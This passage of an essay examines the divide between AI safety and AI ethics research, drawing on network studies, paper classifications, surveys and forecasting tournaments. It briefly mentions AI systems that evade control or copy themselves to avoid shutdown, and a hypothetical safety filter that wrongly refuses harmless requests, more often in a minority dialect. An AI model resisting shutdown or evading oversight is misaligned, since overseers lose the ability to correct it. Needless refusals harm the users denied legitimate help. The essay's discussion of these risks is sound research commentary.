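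| Share of cross-field chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 1%, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| The top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the labels are shuffled, the two groups are no longer divided, yet 52.9% of the chains still pass through the top 1% of researchers. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, as in other sciences. Roytburg and Miller call the connections "exceedingly fragile" because the figure falls to zero when they remove 100 people, but it also falls to zero in the artificial networks.

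Another of their measurements is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it suggests that the two groups have few links between them rather than none.

### Who discusses the other field?

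Researchers can learn a lot from people they never write with, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what researchers in each field write about the other. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for engagement, or how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions. The second was for integration, or how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four categories:

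| Category | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26 papers) | 0.34% (6) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |

Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether it was deliberate. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many of them probably had no reason to. For example, a paper on protecting image classifiers from tampering can be good without discussing labour rights.

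"Radical confrontation" is also too harsh a name for some of the papers. It covers any paper that discusses the other field closely without combining the two sets of concerns, so a patient rebuttal would count. In one example, a 2022 paper, Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that systems in use often lack. This is an ordinary scientific objection, which people in AI safety can answer with evidence about newer systems.

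Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that it had first put in one of the three rarer categories, and 100 chosen at random from those it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two scorers will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the scorers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if they would agree on 50% of papers by chance and actually agree on 74%, kappa is 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

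Agreement with the model was mediocre at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Rereading is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the higher figures don't measure how well the model agrees with people who haven't seen its answers.

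A random check of 100 papers is also too small to catch many of the engaged papers that the model missed. The model scored about 3,370 papers as disengaged. If 2% of those actually belonged in the rarer categories, there would be about 67 more engaged papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 in the study. A random sample of 100 would include only about two of them.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Häggström's impression. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison rests on 32 papers. It also leaves out LessWrong and social media, where people in AI safety do much of their arguing, so it would miss a hostile forum post about AI ethics but count a hostile essay about AI safety in a conference's proceedings. More than 98% of the ethics papers didn't confront AI safety.

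### Do experts see two camps?

Another way to study the gap is to ask the people involved. *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. It classified their work as technical, sociotechnical (studying technology together with the people and institutions around it), governance, or normative (mainly philosophical). Seventy-seven of the 93 said they belonged to more than one research area.

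The participants rated both human extinction and biased decisions among the more serious of several risks. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave each risk similar seriousness ratings, and differed only in that the governance researchers thought the risks were closer in time. This is encouraging, but the participants came mainly from a conference for people interested in both safety and ethics. People who dismiss extinction risk or consider fairness a distraction would be less likely to attend. With only 25 to 32 people in each group, the survey could also have missed moderate differences.

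Technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines least often. The interviews suggest that money, supervisors and colleagues were some of the obstacles, even for researchers who already accepted that the other field's concerns were real. One researcher said a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI but lost the grant. A doctoral student wanted to study social questions, but had a supervisor interested only in better benchmark scores, and was trying to fit those questions into what still looked like an ordinary AI thesis. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

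### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

The earliest well-known proposals for bringing the two groups together predate the quarrel over the pause letter. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to divide concerns about AI into near-term and long-term camps, because the problems are connected. For instance, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will gain staff, legal powers and experience that it could later use to inspect much more dangerous systems.

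In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed something more modest, that people with different worries about AI could support the same policies without settling their philosophical differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had noticed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two people can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one because the species has a right to exist and the other because it might yield a useful medicine.

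Suppose a government proposes that companies must report serious incidents involving AI. Someone in AI ethics might support this to expose discrimination, and someone in AI safety might support it to get early warning of systems that evade control. They can agree on the proposal without accepting each other's forecasts. But their different reasons become a problem when officials have to define an "incident" and decide which companies must report. A law that covered only the models that take the most computing power to train would include the systems that people in AI safety fear most, but not a simple risk score like COMPAS.

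Two public appeals in 2025 followed roughly this approach. In September, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviour they would never allow. It mentioned engineered pandemics alongside mass unemployment and human rights violations. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon signed it. Bannon's joint appearance with Bernie Sanders in September 2026 followed a similar approach.

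Such appeals can show politicians that a concern isn't confined to one faction. But people who sign the same short statement may not support the same law, and the second statement is hard to endorse for anyone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing term. They may see a ban on something they don't expect to exist as harmless, or as another way of advertising it.

Some people want a broader political alliance because they think both kinds of harm come from a few companies that can impose risks on everybody else without asking. On this view, the remedy is to limit those companies' power, whether their product is a clumsy text generator or a near-superintelligence. This appeals to many critics on the left, but it would alienate people in AI safety who work for those companies and think a careful company should stay in the lead. It also doesn't suit every problem, because some harms involve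 public institutions, such as courts that use biased risk scores.

### One theory for both kinds of harm

Other writers want more than an alliance, and argue that the two fields are studying parts of the same problem. In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had helped lead the White House's science office, wrote in the journal Science that engineers can't make AI safe by technical means alone. A system's safety also depends on who uses it, what they use it for and which institutions can correct them. Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, and wanted a wider range of people to decide which harms count.

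The Kentucky judges who responded differently to the same risk scores are one example, and the misconfigured security tests of 2026 are another. But "sociotechnical safety" is still loosely defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is unclear how the work differs in practice from other safety research, and they left the category out of their study. Since it is an obvious place to look for work that bridges the two groups, their figures may understate how much of that work exists.

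In a 2025 paper in Philosophical Studies, Atoosa Kasirzadeh also proposed her own theory, which distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, a very powerful system overwhelms humanity fairly suddenly. In the "accumulative" version, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

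An invented example shows how this could happen. Imagine a society that faces one serious shock a year. If its institutions are healthy, there is a 0.1% chance that it will fail to recover from any one of them. If AI has badly damaged trust, courts and elections, the chance is 1%. Over 30 years, the probability of at least one unrecoverable shock is:

Healthy institutions: 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

Weakened institutions: 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

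Together, the harms in this example make a catastrophe much more likely, though no single one comes close to killing everyone. People in AI safety who accept the theory have a reason to care about present harms, and people in AI ethics can take existential risk seriously without believing in a rogue superintelligence.

The theory depends on the harms building up, but they might not, because societies also repair themselves, for instance when a scandal leads to a better law. The theory also may not satisfy either side. A person who fears a takeover within three years will think that a slow decline is the wrong thing to worry about. People who object to a discriminatory loan program usually do so because it wrongs the applicants, and they may not like being told that the discrimination matters because it could contribute to the end of civilisation.

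### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second in 2026. Its conferences attract more technical safety researchers than the usual ethics conferences do. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there. They praised the association but pointed out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

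Some participants had the same complaint about the event. One researcher in *Studying People to Study AI* thought the attempts at bridging were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". This is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which people share a building and a programme but avoid each other's difficult questions. Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and review panels drawn from both fields. Mixed panels seem more promising, because they would make authors answer objections that friendly readers don't raise. If co-authorship were compulsory, authors could easily write their halves separately without reading each other's work.

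### Eight weeks of argument

The groups might agree more if they talked for longer. The most careful test of this idea is the 2023 project that left worried experts and sceptics so far apart on the risk. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, not researchers on bias. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the 11 worried experts.

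The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The table gives the median for each group:

| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
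| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

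The organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. However, a reader of their summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried experts' argument left out its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. People usually assume instead that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. If one group's expected outcome is treated as normal, that group can demand that the other justify every step.

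The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

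One reason is that a person can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they could, they should have moved already. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried expert who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of reassuring news. The good news would lower the estimate to 6.2%, but its absence would raise it to 29.7%, and the average is where the expert started:

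0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The two groups also reasoned somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. The worried experts gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future and wanted demonstrations. A good crux for each group, meaning a question whose answer would shift its members' views, was whether others in the group would change their minds. This may be because people follow their peers, or because they assume that people they trust would change their minds only if there were new evidence.

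*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament that had many more questions and a similar result. Specialists and superforecasters were given incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much in four months. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall and had both underestimated progress in AI, so we can't use these results to decide which group to believe.

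Adversarial collaborations seem to do better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, of the researchers who had tried one, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both sides now understood better when each theory held. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on human extinction.

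The AI project still found some common ground. Some sceptics thought that even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One saw no reason why governments should respond differently to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die and a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This is an excellent example of the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe, because the sceptic and the worried experts agreed that governments should act on the risk while still disagreeing enormously about its size.

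### The case against bridging

Some disagreements are worth having in public. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS led to proofs that their tests of fairness conflict, and those proofs were more useful than a joint statement in favour of fair algorithms would have been. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, and that two fields working separately may find things a single field would miss.

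Efforts to bridge the two groups can also hide a real conflict. For example, some people in AI safety want to stop companies from letting anyone download their most capable models, because a terrorist could remove the safeguards. Some people in AI ethics want to encourage such releases, because otherwise a few companies will decide who can use and study the technology. A committee might satisfy both sides by endorsing "responsible openness", but when a company asks whether it may release a particular model, the committee will have to decide against one of them.

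A merger would be riskier for research on algorithmic bias than for AI safety, which has much richer funders. A joint field could easily adopt AI safety's vocabulary, benchmarks and idea of a serious problem. Researchers might add a small survey of users to a technical paper to make it look as though they had consulted the people affected. *Studying People to Study AI* calls this "human-washing" and warns that it could become a routine requirement that nobody takes seriously. A government could also cut the work on bias from a joint programme, as Britain's did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute. An independent body for algorithmic discrimination might have been harder to abolish.

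People in AI safety have their own reason for caution. If "safety" comes to include every harm that AI can do, a company could satisfy its critics by making its chatbot more polite while continuing to build something it can't control. The people who coined the term "AI existential safety" were trying to avoid this.

These objections are strongest against attempts to merge the two communities or reconcile their philosophies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mostly avoid both and recommend that researchers work together on particular problems. They admit that some disagreements can't be resolved and that their approach may undervalue the alternatives.

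### Where joint work looks most useful

Papers that bridge the two fields mostly discuss values and governance, where the fields' disagreements are oldest, and hardly ever discuss engineering problems that a team could test. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, about 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making systems robust against attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers.

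One such problem is that safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. Imagine a filter that stops 99% of requests for help with weapons. It also wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests in standard English and 8% of those in a minority dialect. If a tenth of harmless requests are in the dialect, the overall rate of wrong refusals is:

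0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%

A safety team that looked only at the totals would think the filter excellent, while a fairness team that looked only at the refusals might demand a weaker one without knowing how many dangerous requests it would let through. Together, they could look for a filter that does better on both counts, and if there isn't one, they would at least know the trade-off. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat groups equally.

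Both fields also question whether tests of AI measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks come with no definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe, a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not". Either mistake can lead a company to release a system it wrongly believes is safe. About three quarters of the engaged papers in each field raise doubts about how much such evidence proves, though a language model sorted the papers on this point and nobody independently checked its work.

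Companies and governments already rely on these tests to decide which systems to release. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could therefore improve a test together this year, even if one thinks the chance of extinction is 20% and the other thinks the question is absurd.
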